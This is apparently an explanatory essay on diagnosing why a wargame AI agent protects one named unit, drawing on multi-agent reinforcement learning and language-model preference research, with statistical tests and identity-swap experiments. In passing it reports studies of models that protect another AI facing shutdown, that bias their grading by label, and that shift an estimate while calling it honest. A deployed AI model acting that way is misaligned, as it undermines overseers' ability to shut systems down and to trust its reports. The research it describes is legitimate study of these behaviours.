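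The AI may also actually play badly without Alder, because it has had no practice. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studied teams that lose control of a member. In the simplest test, two agents had to touch two buttons on a grid. After ordinary training, each agent went straight to the nearer button. When one agent froze, the other touched its own button and then wandered without touching the second. It couldn't see that its partner had stopped, which made the task harder. Agents trained with occasional failures went on to touch both buttons.

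Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison in StarCraft II, where a failed unit moved at random for the whole battle. The table shows average win rates over five training runs with different seeds, in two battles against five Zealots, which fight at close range.

| Battle and chance that each unit fails | Ordinary training | Training with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Eight Marines, 1% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
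| Eight Marines, 10% | 71.6% | 81.1% |
| Three Stalkers, 1% | 67.0% | 88.6% |
| Three Stalkers, 10% | 56.9% | 79.2% |

The result is clearer for the Marines. Training with failures made no difference when failures were rare but added 9.5 points when they were common, as we would expect if the agents had learned to cope with missing teammates. The Stalkers gained about as much at 1% as at 10%, so most of their improvement probably came from better play in general. Neither battle matches Alder's case exactly, because a unit that moves at random can get in the way, unlike a dead one, and because the failures struck all units equally.

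An agent that avoids a sacrifice for these reasons doesn't have the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a loss of competence in new situations, and an agent that is trying to win but overestimates how much losing Alder reduces its chances is closer to the second. If the agent would win 70% of games after the sacrifice but estimates 50%, it has misjudged its position. If it would win only 50% because it plays badly without Alder, its estimate is correct but it lacks skill. Withdrawing is then the better choice for this agent, even though a stronger player would hold.

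Practice at playing without Alder should help the agent with either fault, but changing the reward would not address the cause. An agent that has come to value Alder itself may make the same retreats, but the two kinds of agent should differ when sacrificing Alder wins the game at once. An agent that only misjudges long games without Alder has much less reason to refuse that sacrifice, because it will not have to play on.

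### How one unit gets its own habits

These explanations work only if something in the input lets the network tell Alder from Unit 5. Many developers add such information deliberately.

In team games, developers often give every unit a copy of the same network, which speeds up learning because each copy benefits from the experience of all. But two copies with the same input make the same choice, or choose with the same odds. If two identical units see two gaps in a wall, both may head for the same gap. *QMIX* therefore adds an identity code to each unit's input, and Samvelyan and colleagues do the same in their SMAC experiments. With six units, the code is a list of five 0s and a single 1, whose position identifies the unit. Alder would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and Birch (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

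Researchers still use these codes. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added them in a task where agents must spread out over several landmarks, and the success rate rose from 55% to about 71%. The same change also gave each agent a record of its previous action, and the comparison used a single seed, so the result doesn't show how much the codes contributed.

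Sharing a network doesn't force the units to behave alike once they have codes. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that a single network can represent the best policy for each of several different agents, provided that the input always shows which agent it is controlling. As *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, the only parts of such a network that belong to one agent are its entry in the code and the links from that entry. The first layer computes

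h = f(Wo + uᵢ)

where o is what unit i observes, W is the set of weights that all units share, f is a fixed function, and uᵢ is a short list of numbers that only unit i uses. (Any constant that applies to every unit can go into Wo.) A habit peculiar to Alder can sit in u₁.

In a simplified example, a unit retreats whenever its chance of dying next turn plus its personal offset exceeds 0.6. With an offset of 0, Unit 5 retreats when the risk exceeds 60%. If training has left Alder with an offset of 0.4, Alder retreats when the risk exceeds 20%. Both units use the same rule, and neither the reward nor the shared weights contain anything specific to Alder.

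A code of this kind identifies the unit that a copy of the network controls, but not which teammate is which. It can explain why Alder retreats early, but it can't alone explain why Unit 5 would step in front of Alder and die in its place. For that, Unit 5's input has to distinguish Alder from its other teammates, for instance by always listing Alder first, or Alder has to stand out in some other way, such as by its position. A single network that commands the whole side, with a fixed row for each unit, always has this information. Developers can check in the replays whether Alder saves itself or other units save it, and compare that with what each unit's input contains.

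The codes don't favour any particular unit at the start, apart from small random differences in the initial network. But teams often need their members to do different things, and units may settle into different jobs by accident during training. *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds an objective that rewards behaviour by which an observer could tell the agents apart. In one test, four agents start in a central room and collect dots from the four rooms around it. They get in each other's way if they all choose the same room, and with the extra objective they learned to spread out. This method rewards units for behaving differently, but not for any particular unit's survival.

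If holding the crossing requires one unit in reserve, Alder may just happen to be that unit, and a 4% loss rate would then be part of good play. In that case, retraining from a different random seed should often put another unit in reserve. If Alder is the safest unit in every run, the cause is more likely something that stays the same between runs, such as its starting square or the order of the training scenarios.

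## Language-model players and what names mean to them

The agents in the last two sections learned their game by playing it. A general-purpose language model usually hasn't, so no reward for holding the crossing ever shaped its habits, and the developers have no training log to search. They do have the prompt, which is everything the model reads before it moves, including its objective. (Developers sometimes train a language model further on a particular game, and then the causes in the last two sections apply to it too.)

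Suppose the prompt reads "Hold the crossing at turn 30; losses do not matter", and the model still withdraws a unit named Alder when this makes a win less likely. The prompt stated the right objective, so the preference for saving Alder came from the model. If the prompt reads only "Lead your side well", the same retreat is hard to call a mistake. Many good commanders would try to bring their soldiers home, and nobody told the model that a win with one survivor is worth as much as a win with six. A better prompt should fix the second case but may not fix the first.

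### Do models rank the things they choose between?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, introduced a way of measuring preferences that later studies have adopted and criticized. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring an answer of A or B. They generally asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options because some models tend to pick one letter.

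They then fitted what statisticians call a Thurstonian model, which treats the worth of each outcome as a number that varies somewhat from one question to the next. If outcome x has average worth μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If Alder's survival had an average worth 0.5 higher than Unit 5's, and both had a variance of 1, the model would choose to save Alder 64% of the time.

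Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and z over x. Random choices would produce cycles a quarter of the time. Some of the rankings concerned whose life to save. Mazeika and colleagues used choices between different numbers of lives to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They add that asking the same model directly may produce a denial of any such preference.

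In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The outcomes covered four topics: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. For each of the 28 combinations of model and topic, they fitted a ranking to some of the choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were correct 94.4% of the time on average and 88.9% in the worst case, so the consistency wasn't limited to the models that Mazeika and colleagues tested.

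Researchers disagree about whether such rankings reflect the model's preferences or the way the questions are asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one. In a separate test of five models on survey questions, reversing the answer options or asking for a number instead of words often shifted the answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries' human respondents.

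Mazeika and colleagues had checked for some of this. GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question or relabelled the options. When a model answered A regardless of which outcome was listed there, they counted it as indifferent, and the fitted rankings then predicted its other choices better. But none of these checks let the model choose a neutral answer.

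The forced choice may be more relevant to a wargame, because a commander who has to leave one unit at the ford can't answer "No preference". Even a slight preference could decide which of two interchangeable units stays behind, and over 500 games it could make Alder's loss rate differ from Unit 5's without reducing the number of wins. Khan and colleagues' result is some reason to doubt that the same preference would outweigh a ten-point drop in the chance of winning, but it is weak evidence, because a model may also have learned that the neutral answer is the polite one.

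Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, questioned whether a single ranking lies behind a model's choices. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items, using four wordings and showing each pair in both orders. In one of the four tasks, taken from the Moral Machine dilemmas about a runaway car, the models chose which of two people to sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Random noise around one ranking could not explain the inconsistencies they found, even within a single wording and order.

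Another proposed explanation for a model's inconsistent answers is that each answer comes from one of several rankings, all consistent in themselves. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with about 2.6 for human respondents. The highest figures are uncertain because, on artificial data, the method worked well with up to four rankings but less well with five. Models were also inconsistent when comparing the populations of American cities, so the inconsistencies needn't come from conflicting values.

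This contradicts Mazeika and colleagues less than it seems to. Suppose a model chooses x over y 80% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. If its choices follow a single noisy ranking, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues' test would count 70% as a violation, although there is no cycle because the model still usually chooses x over z. One ranking can therefore predict most of a model's choices and still leave errors that aren't random. Chawla and colleagues also tested no models larger than 35 billion parameters, while Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in their largest models.

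If a language model at the crossing switched between rankings, it might guard Alder in some games and treat it like any other unit in the rest. The loss rates limit how often this could happen. If Alder never died in the games where the model guarded it, and died in 31% of the others, as Unit 5 does overall, those other games could make up only about 13% of the total before Alder's loss rate rose above 4%.

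### From stated preferences to play

A model's questionnaire rankings may be a poor guide to what it does when given a task. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted worth more than 60% of the time. That match is far from perfect, and the test still measured answers to questions rather than behavior during a task.

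Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Three judge models then compared pairs of results without seeing what the sponsor had promised. The table shows how often the first version in each pair won, excluding ties.

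| Versions that the judges compared | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Prompt with an appeal to do well, against one without | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer in the prompt, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked highly, although the judges could detect extra effort when the prompt asked for it. But saving Alder is a choice between outcomes and doesn't require the model to write better orders. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A preference for Alder could therefore affect who holds the ford even if it never makes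 the model try harder.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied something closer to the situation at the crossing. They wrote 24 personas with different priorities and had models adopt each persona, take 15 standard preference tests, and play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play, but a description fitted to play in one game helped to predict play in the others. So a developer who wants to know whether a language model favours Alder will probably learn more from other wargames than from a questionnaire.

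Abels and colleagues also separate what a player values from how it decides. Their description allows for a short planning horizon, a habit of repeating the last move, and occasional lapses. A model that looks only one turn ahead would pull back any threatened unit, because the loss comes next turn and the benefit of holding comes at turn 30. This would look like concern for the unit, but the model would be just as likely to save Unit 5 in the same position.

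### What a name carries

None of these studies changed the name of an otherwise identical game piece. The nearest evidence comes from labels on written work. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a file of answers to grade. A single model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. Every agent they tested gave higher scores to answers attributed to more capable models. Anthropic's Claude Code also scored answers labelled Claude Opus 3 above answers labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Those opposite leanings can't be explained by capability, even if a more capable model's label might be a fair clue to quality. Betley and colleagues say the biases across their study were often small.

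An association in the training text need not affect a model's decisions. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites findings that GPT-4o links men strongly with male-dominated jobs in a word-association test, yet doesn't systematically favour men when it picks candidates for those jobs. Similarly, a model may associate the name "Alder" with trees, a surname or a character in a novel without this affecting its orders.

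The existing replays contain some evidence on this, because the crossing has a second unit with a personal name, Birch. If any personal name leads the player to treat a unit as a character worth saving, Birch should die about as rarely as Alder. If Birch dies as often as Unit 5, the cause must be something particular to Alder, which could be the word itself, its place in the unit list or its starting square. An identity swap, which exchanges the names and changes nothing else, can distinguish the effect of the word from the effects of the other two.

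### Notes, nicknames and shared history

A long game produces more text than a language model can take in at once, so developers often let the model keep notes. Futurism (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept a changing "knowledge base" while it played Pokémon Red. The model also nicknamed its team. It called its first Pokémon, a Squirtle, "Shell", and chose "SPIKE" to lead one battle, mentioning that SPIKE had full health.

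Neither Futurism nor Engadget reports that the nicknames made Claude more protective. The one relevant episode suggests the opposite, because Claude had its whole team faint on purpose to leave a cave. According to Engadget, it then deleted its notes on the cave because it mistakenly believed it had found the way through. So the notes can be wrong, and the model will keep playing from whatever remains in them.

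Wrong notes could give a model a favourite by accident. Suppose each of the six identical infantry units has an even chance of winning each of its first three fights. In 55% of games, at least one unit will win all three. If that unit is Alder, the model may write "Alder is our best unit, keep it safe" and hold it back, so that no later fight corrects the note. But the lucky unit would vary from game to game. For the model to protect Alder more than the other units over 500 games, the notes would have to carry over between games, or something else would have to draw the model's attention to Alder first. Clearing the notes before every game would rule out the first possibility.

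Telling a model about its history with another party can also change how it treats that party. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) told models about their past dealings with another AI system that faced shutdown. The models protected the system without being instructed to, and did so more when the history was cooperative. Other researchers repeated part of the work and found an effect in the same direction, but their samples were too small to confirm its size. They also replaced the AI system with a human employee who might lose their job, and the rate of protection did not differ significantly. A note such as "Alder saved us at the bridge" is a history of this kind, but neither group tested anything like an infantry piece, which is very different from a colleague.

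### Training against harm

Developers train general-purpose models not to help with harm, which might make a model reluctant to order even imaginary soldiers to their deaths. Zhou and Ackerman's results for harmful causes show that such training can affect a task the model appears to be doing normally. They chose causes that models had probably learned to reject and removed outright refusals before comparing the outputs. The remaining work was still worse than work for no cause, most clearly for grant abstracts, where the harmful version won only 29.9% of the time.

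Betley and colleagues found that moral preferences can also distort models' estimates. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted at least somewhat towards the side that favoured the good cause. In one example, with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered its estimate in steps to 36 million, while its reasoning summary repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

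Something similar could happen at the ford. A language model might start with the correct estimate of 70% for holding, then lower it to 55% so that withdrawing, at 60%, looks better. Its orders would match its stated estimate, so its written reasons would suggest that it had simply misjudged the position.

Training models against harm doesn't reliably control how they play, though. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) had models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with moral stakes. How morally they played depended strongly on the type of game and on some of the moral framings. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), summarising that study, reports that no model consistently chose the moral option when it conflicted with the model's incentives.

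A general reluctance to lose soldiers would also apply to Unit 5. By itself, it predicts low losses across the whole side and perhaps more defeats, so it can't explain a gap of 27 points between two units. It could contribute to such a gap if "Alder" reads like a person and "Unit 5" like equipment, but no study has tested this.

### The objective in the prompt

In 2026, wargame researchers disagreed about how much a model's conduct depends on the objective it receives. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had run simulated nuclear crises between three leading models, and the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, find this unsurprising given the models' training data. The classic texts of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and strategists have written comparatively little on how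 to de-escalate or end a war.

A reply in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, reported different results from a game in which two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. When the players could set their own aims, the crisis ended without war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, the researchers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. The researchers suggest that escalation depends on the game's objectives, not the model's disposition.

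They also say that three cases with a few runs each can't show which of the two explanations is right. Their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, and they don't know which difference mattered: the games specified no goals at first, and players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. Their third case is better evidence than the comparison with Payne because the change they describe there was the new objective, but a few runs could still differ by chance.

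Both explanations could be partly right. An objective may commit Red to winning the dispute, while the methods of winning that the model considers come from its training text. At the crossing, a model with a vague objective might imitate the good commanders in stories and memoirs, who know their soldiers by name. The same model might readily sacrifice Alder once the prompt makes the crossing the only goal.

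The reply also warns that running one model a thousand times measures that model very precisely, including its biases, but does not show which part of the result is bias. Giving the same prompt to models from several developers would help. If only one of them protects Alder, the cause is probably in that model. If all of them do, the prompt or the scenario is the more likely cause, but shared training text is still possible, because Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings larger models produce are more alike.

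Sometimes the prompt mentions the unit. A briefing that calls Alder "your most experienced squad" works much like a survival bonus in a reward function. An accidental mention might matter too, for example if the prompt shows the model how to write its moves with the sample order "Alder, fall back to the road". Small cues can have measurable effects, as with "skilled" and "world-class" in Zhou and Ackerman's table. Developers therefore need to search everything the model reads, including the rules, tool descriptions and saved notes.

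The developers can also add a sentence saying that all six units are interchangeable and that losing them doesn't matter. Abels and colleagues found that persona instructions broadly produced the priorities they described, with exceptions that varied by model and game. In Betley and colleagues' grading test, an instruction to rate fairly removed the bias from Claude Code but not from Codex. If the retreats stop after the new sentence is added, the developers have a remedy, though they won't know whether it corrected a vague objective or overrode a preference for Alder. If the retreats continue and reduce the number of wins, a vague objective can no longer explain them.

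## Testing whether the name is what matters

Before rewriting a prompt or a reward, the developers should check that the agent treats Alder differently and that the name is the reason. They should write down what counts as protection before measuring it. The loss rate is the share of games in which a unit dies. The other two rates cover only turns on which an enemy could attack the unit next. The retreat rate is the share of those turns on which the unit moves out of reach, and the escort rate is the share on which another unit moves between it and the enemy.

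Someone who has watched the replays and expects to see protection can read almost any move as protective. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that researchers had based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that a network's output is most sensitive to. Only three of the claims had more direct experimental evidence. Some of the 46 were impossible to refute, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. By contrast, an experiment could refute the claim that a unit called Alder retreats from attacks that an identical unit with another name stays to absorb.

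The comparison should also match units by type and situation. Suppose the agent pulls back any damaged unit 90% of the time and any undamaged unit 30% of the time, whatever its name. If Alder is damaged on 80% of the turns when an enemy threatens it, and Unit 5 on only 20%, Alder will retreat 78% of the time and Unit 5 42%. The 36-point gap disappears when the developers compare damaged units with damaged units. But matching can also hide protection. If the agent guards Alder by keeping it away from the front, a comparison limited to turns when both units are at the front misses most of that protection. It therefore makes sense to match for the retreat and escort rates but not for the loss rate.

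### How many games, and how many agents

The developers should fix the number of games in advance. If they check the gap after every batch and stop as soon as it looks convincing, they will often find gaps that aren't real. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two loss rates p₁ and p₂ with the usual 5% test, each rate needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

games. About 30 games are enough to tell 4% from 31%, but telling 26% from 31% takes about 1,270. Samvelyan and colleagues play 32 test games at a time to track win rates during training. With 32 games, a loss rate of 30% is uncertain by about 16 points either way.

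If Alder's 4% and Unit 5's 31% came from separate sets of 500 games, the standard error of the 27-point gap would be √(0.04 × 0.96/500 + 0.31 × 0.69/500), or 2.25 points. The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 22.6 to 31.4 points.

But the two units fought in the same 500 games, so their losses are linked. A rout may kill both, or one may die in the other's place. A paired comparison allows for this by using the games in which exactly one of the two dies. If only Unit 5 dies in b games and only Alder dies in c games, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

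√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

If both units died in 15 games, then b = 140 and c = 5, and the interval is 22.9 to 31.1. This is hardly different from before, because Alder dies so rarely. Pairing matters more for units that usually die together. If Unit 3 died in 170 games and Unit 5 in 155, and both died in 150 of those games, treating the games as separate sets would give a gap of 3 points with an interval from −2.8 to 8.8. The paired interval is 1.1 to 4.9, which excludes zero. When one unit tends to die in the other's place, the separate-sets interval is too narrow.

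The 500 games are good evidence about the agent that played them, but a single agent is poor evidence about the method that trained it. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend five independent training runs. If the developers train four more agents, the probability that Alder is the safest of the six units in all four by chance is 1 in 6⁴, or 1 in 1,296. The first agent doesn't count because its games drew attention to Alder.

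### The identity swap

In the original scenario Alder occupies slot 1 and Unit 5 occupies slot 5, and each slot has its own starting square. For the identity swap, the developers exchange only the names and play another 500 games, with Unit 5 in slot 1 and Alder in slot 5. Together with the original games, these give a loss rate for each combination of name and slot:

| Name | Slot 1 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|
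| Alder | 4% | 6% |
| Unit 5 | 29% | 31% |

The name effect is the difference between the names, averaged over the two slots, which is ½[(29 − 4) + (31 − 6)] = 25 points. The slot effect is the difference between the slots, averaged over the two names, which is ½[(6 − 4) + (31 − 29)] = 2 points. The two effects always add up to the original gap, which here is 27 points. If we treat the four rates as independent, each effect has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the slot effect could well be zero.

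Alder stayed safe when the name moved to a new starting square, so its safety is unlikely to come from blocking the ford or from a bonus the agent earned for the view from Alder's hill. The reward may still have listed Alder by name, training may have given the agent a habit tied to the name, or a language model used in the agent may already have had a preference for it.

The swap could equally have produced the opposite pattern:

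| Name | Slot 1 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4% | 31% |
| Unit 5 | 4% | 31% |

Here the name effect is zero and the slot effect is 27 points, so the agent protects whichever unit starts in slot 1. The reward could still be the cause, since the bonus for the view would produce exactly this table. If the slot also determines the unit's row in the agent's input, the developers need another swap that changes the row but not the square.

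The averages can mislead when protection depends on the combination of name and slot. Suppose Alder died in 4% of games in slot 1, and units in each of the other three name-slot combinations died in 31%. The average effects of name and slot would both be 13.5 points, although neither protects a unit by itself. An agent that had only seen Alder in slot 1 might behave like this.

### Exchanging a network's inputs

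For a trained network, the "name" may be an identity code or a row in the input, and the developers can try a swap on a single position without playing a game. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the condition that a policy should meet if its units are interchangeable:

f(σ·x) = σ·f(x)

Here x is the list of the units' inputs, f(x) is the list of their orders, and σ is any reordering of the list. If the developers swap the entries for Alder and Unit 5, their orders should swap too, and the other four should stay the same. A critic's estimate shouldn't change.

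Ordinary networks rarely meet these conditions exactly. Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2019) point out in *PIC* that an ordinary critic can give 4! = 24 different estimates of the same position with four identical agents. A small change after a swap is therefore no sign of a preference. The developers should compare it with the change from swapping Unit 3 and Unit 4, which the agent seems to treat alike.

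The swap has to cover the agent's orders as well as its inputs, or orders will go to the wrong unit. In SMAC, a Medivac heals a teammate by choosing that teammate's number. If the swap labels the unit in slot 5 as Alder and the network orders the Medivac to heal Alder, the test code has to send the healing to slot 5. Many networks also keep a memory between turns, so the swap should start on the first turn.

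Trained agents use identity codes. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that on almost all the SMAC maps tested, agents that received codes outperformed agents that shared a network without them. But an agent may use the code instead of observing the battle. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents whose policies received only their identity code and the current time step. On several maps these agents won about as often as agents that could see friends and enemies, and the approach failed to produce a good policy on only four of the 14 maps. SMAC's starting positions and unit types never change, so an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

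If the agent at the crossing had learned this way, the unit that received Alder's code would make the moves meant for Alder's starting square. It might walk straight into the enemy, or it might survive because the memorised route leads away from the fighting, and the developers could mistake this for an effect of the name. To check, they can change the enemy's approach and see whether the unit's retreat changes too.

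### Renaming units for a language model

With a language model, the developers can exchange two names throughout the prompt, including the saved notes and sample orders. They can also test which property of a name matters by writing three more versions of the prompt. The first gives all six units numbers. The second gives Alder an invented name that is unlikely to be in the model's training data, such as "Tavrin", and the third gives it the name of a famous general. If the model protects Tavrin as much as it protected Alder, but stops protecting the unit when it is called Unit 1, a personal name is probably enough. If it protects only the unit named after the general, the training data about him probably matters. The developers should run each version with and without the unit's history, because a note that the unit once saved the army could also be why the model protects it.

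Published experiments suggest that names can have a real but small effect in games. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) describes 14,000 games of a small version of Mafia, in which language models try to identify and vote out a hidden "mafioso". Players called Bob won 55.96% of their games and players called Diana 53.76%, each with an uncertainty of 0.48 points. By the formula above, detecting a difference that small would take about 8,000 games per name. The paper also reports a mild gender bias, but the gap of 0.4 points is smaller than its uncertainty. Speaking order mattered more than names. The mafioso won 41.45% of games when speaking last, compared with 35.41% overall. A list of units in a prompt also has an order, so if a test moves Alder down the list while renaming it, an effect of order could look like an effect of the name.

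*Ethical Considerations of Large Language Models in Game Playing* (2025) tested models on the social deduction game Werewolf, with the other players' first names either given or left out. In one of three scenarios, giving the names changed more than half of the decisions. But a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so developers should first count how often their AI's orders change when the prompt stays the same.

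Replacement names should not describe the unit. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a language model scoring cybersecurity strategies often rated a poor strategy labelled "optimal defender" as highly as the truly optimal one, or higher. A unit name like "Veteran" or "Reserve" would likewise give the model a cue about how to use the unit.

### How a swap can mislead

An agent may lose Alder more often after a swap only because the unfamiliar input makes it play badly. Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, trained an ordinary network to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart, using five numbers such as the cart's position and speed. When they shuffled the order of the numbers, its average score over 1,000 test episodes fell from 593 to 38. A network designed to handle any order scored 472 before the shuffle and 471 after. The ordinary network's score fell because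 it received a speed where it had been trained on a position, not because it favoured a particular input. Swapping two infantry units is a milder change, because both rows contain the same kinds of numbers.

Smaller changes can also disrupt play. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered 15 Atari games, mostly to make them easier. People did better on 13 of them, but agents trained with IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based methods, lost more than half their performance on 10. Colour changes had little effect on agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels, so how much a new name disturbs a network may depend on how the name reaches it. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed score in the maze game Amidar, and their agent earned less reward, typically because it died earlier.

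The developers can check for this by looking at how the rest of the side performs. Suppose Alder gets a new name and its loss rate rises from 4% to 30%. If the win rate and the other units' losses stay the same, Alder has probably lost its protection. If the side also wins far fewer games and Unit 6 dies more often, the new name has probably disturbed play in general. Swapping the names of two existing units is safer than introducing a new name, because the agent was trained with both names.

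Swapping two pieces' names can also swap hidden properties. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally changes something else that matters. For instance, the game might store extra armour under Alder's name without listing it. Exchanging the names in the scenario file would then move the armour too, and whichever piece was called Alder would have the low loss rate even if the agent ignored names. Changing the name only in what the agent sees avoids this, because the armour stays with the original piece. But the agent may have learned in training that Alder hits harder than its listed strength suggests. It would then protect any piece that appeared under that name, and in normal games it would be right to. The developers therefore also need to search the game's data for anything stored under Alder's name.

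Comparing many units produces some findings by chance. Six units make 15 pairs, and with three measures of protection there are 45 comparisons. Even if the agent treated all six alike, about two of the 45 would pass a 5% test on average. The developers can divide the 5% threshold by 45, which lowers it to about 0.1%, or they can use the first 500 games to choose a pair and new games to test it. The gap between Alder and Unit 5 is 12 times its standard error and would pass either way, but a five-point gap between Birch and Unit 6 might not.

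They should also count games, not turns, as separate evidence. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of Amidar and compared each enemy's distance from the player with how strongly a saliency map highlighted that enemy. The relationship looked highly significant for two of the five enemies, but in opposite directions. When the researchers deliberately moved the enemies, they found no significant relationship for any of the five. One likely reason is that successive frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 of them contain far less information than 1,000 independent observations. Similarly, thirty turns of Alder retreating from the same attacker are close to a single observation.

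## Measuring what the agent gives up to save a unit

An identity swap can show that the agent treats Alder differently because of its name, but not that this makes the agent win less often. If Unit 5 would do just as well at the ford as Alder, always sending Unit 5 is harmless. The designers care about how much the agent reduces its chance of winning in order to save a unit.

To measure what the agent gives up to save Alder, the developers save a game on a turn when Alder can either hold the ford and die or withdraw. From that save, they run 1,000 games in which they force Alder to hold and 1,000 in which they force it to withdraw, letting the agent play each one on to turn 30. The table shows invented results for the average reward under three scoring rules. The bonus is extra reward for Alder being alive at turn 30, whether or not its side wins.

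| Result | Alder holds | Alder withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Side wins | 62% | 54% |
| Alder survives | 0% | 95% |
| Reward with no bonus | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Reward with a bonus of 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.5875 |
| Reward with a bonus of 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.6825 |

The agent's estimated win rate is 8 percentage points lower when it saves Alder in this position. The standard error of that difference is √(0.62 × 0.38/1000 + 0.54 × 0.46/1000), or 2.2 points, so the 95% interval is about 3.7 to 12.3 points. Saving Alder here therefore almost certainly makes the agent win less often. If it had not lowered the win rate, the designers would have had no reason to object to the retreat.

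Forcing a single order may not be enough if the sacrifice takes several turns. In a three-turn sacrifice, an agent that prefers to save Alder will withdraw it on the second turn, so the developers have to force Alder's orders for all three and let the agent command the other units. The saved game also has to include any memory that the agent and its opponent carry between turns, which for a language model is the text it has read and written so far. The forced order should replace both the model's own order and the reasoning behind it, or the model may read its old argument for withdrawing Alder and reverse the order.

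The continuations also have to differ from one another. If the game at the crossing has no dice and neither player varies its moves, all 1,000 continuations will be identical. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had this problem in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, when they played thousands of chess games between copies of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which makes nearly the same moves every time under the same conditions. They chose the first 20 moves of each game (counting both sides) at random, favoring moves that AlphaZero had examined more often.

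One position is weak evidence of the agent's general behaviour, so the developers should repeat the test on about 50 positions, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, such as the first turn in each game on which an enemy threatens Alder. With 200 continuations per choice, the largest measured drop in win rate among 50 positions would average about 11 percentage points even if saving Alder had no effect on the win rate in any of them. If the developers single out a position because its measured drop is large, they should therefore measure it again with new continuations.

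### The break-even weight

The specified reward favours saving Alder if the bonus makes up for the lost wins. The break-even weight is the bonus at which the two choices bring the same expected reward:

b* = (win rate if sacrificed − win rate if saved) / (survival rate if saved − survival rate if sacrificed)

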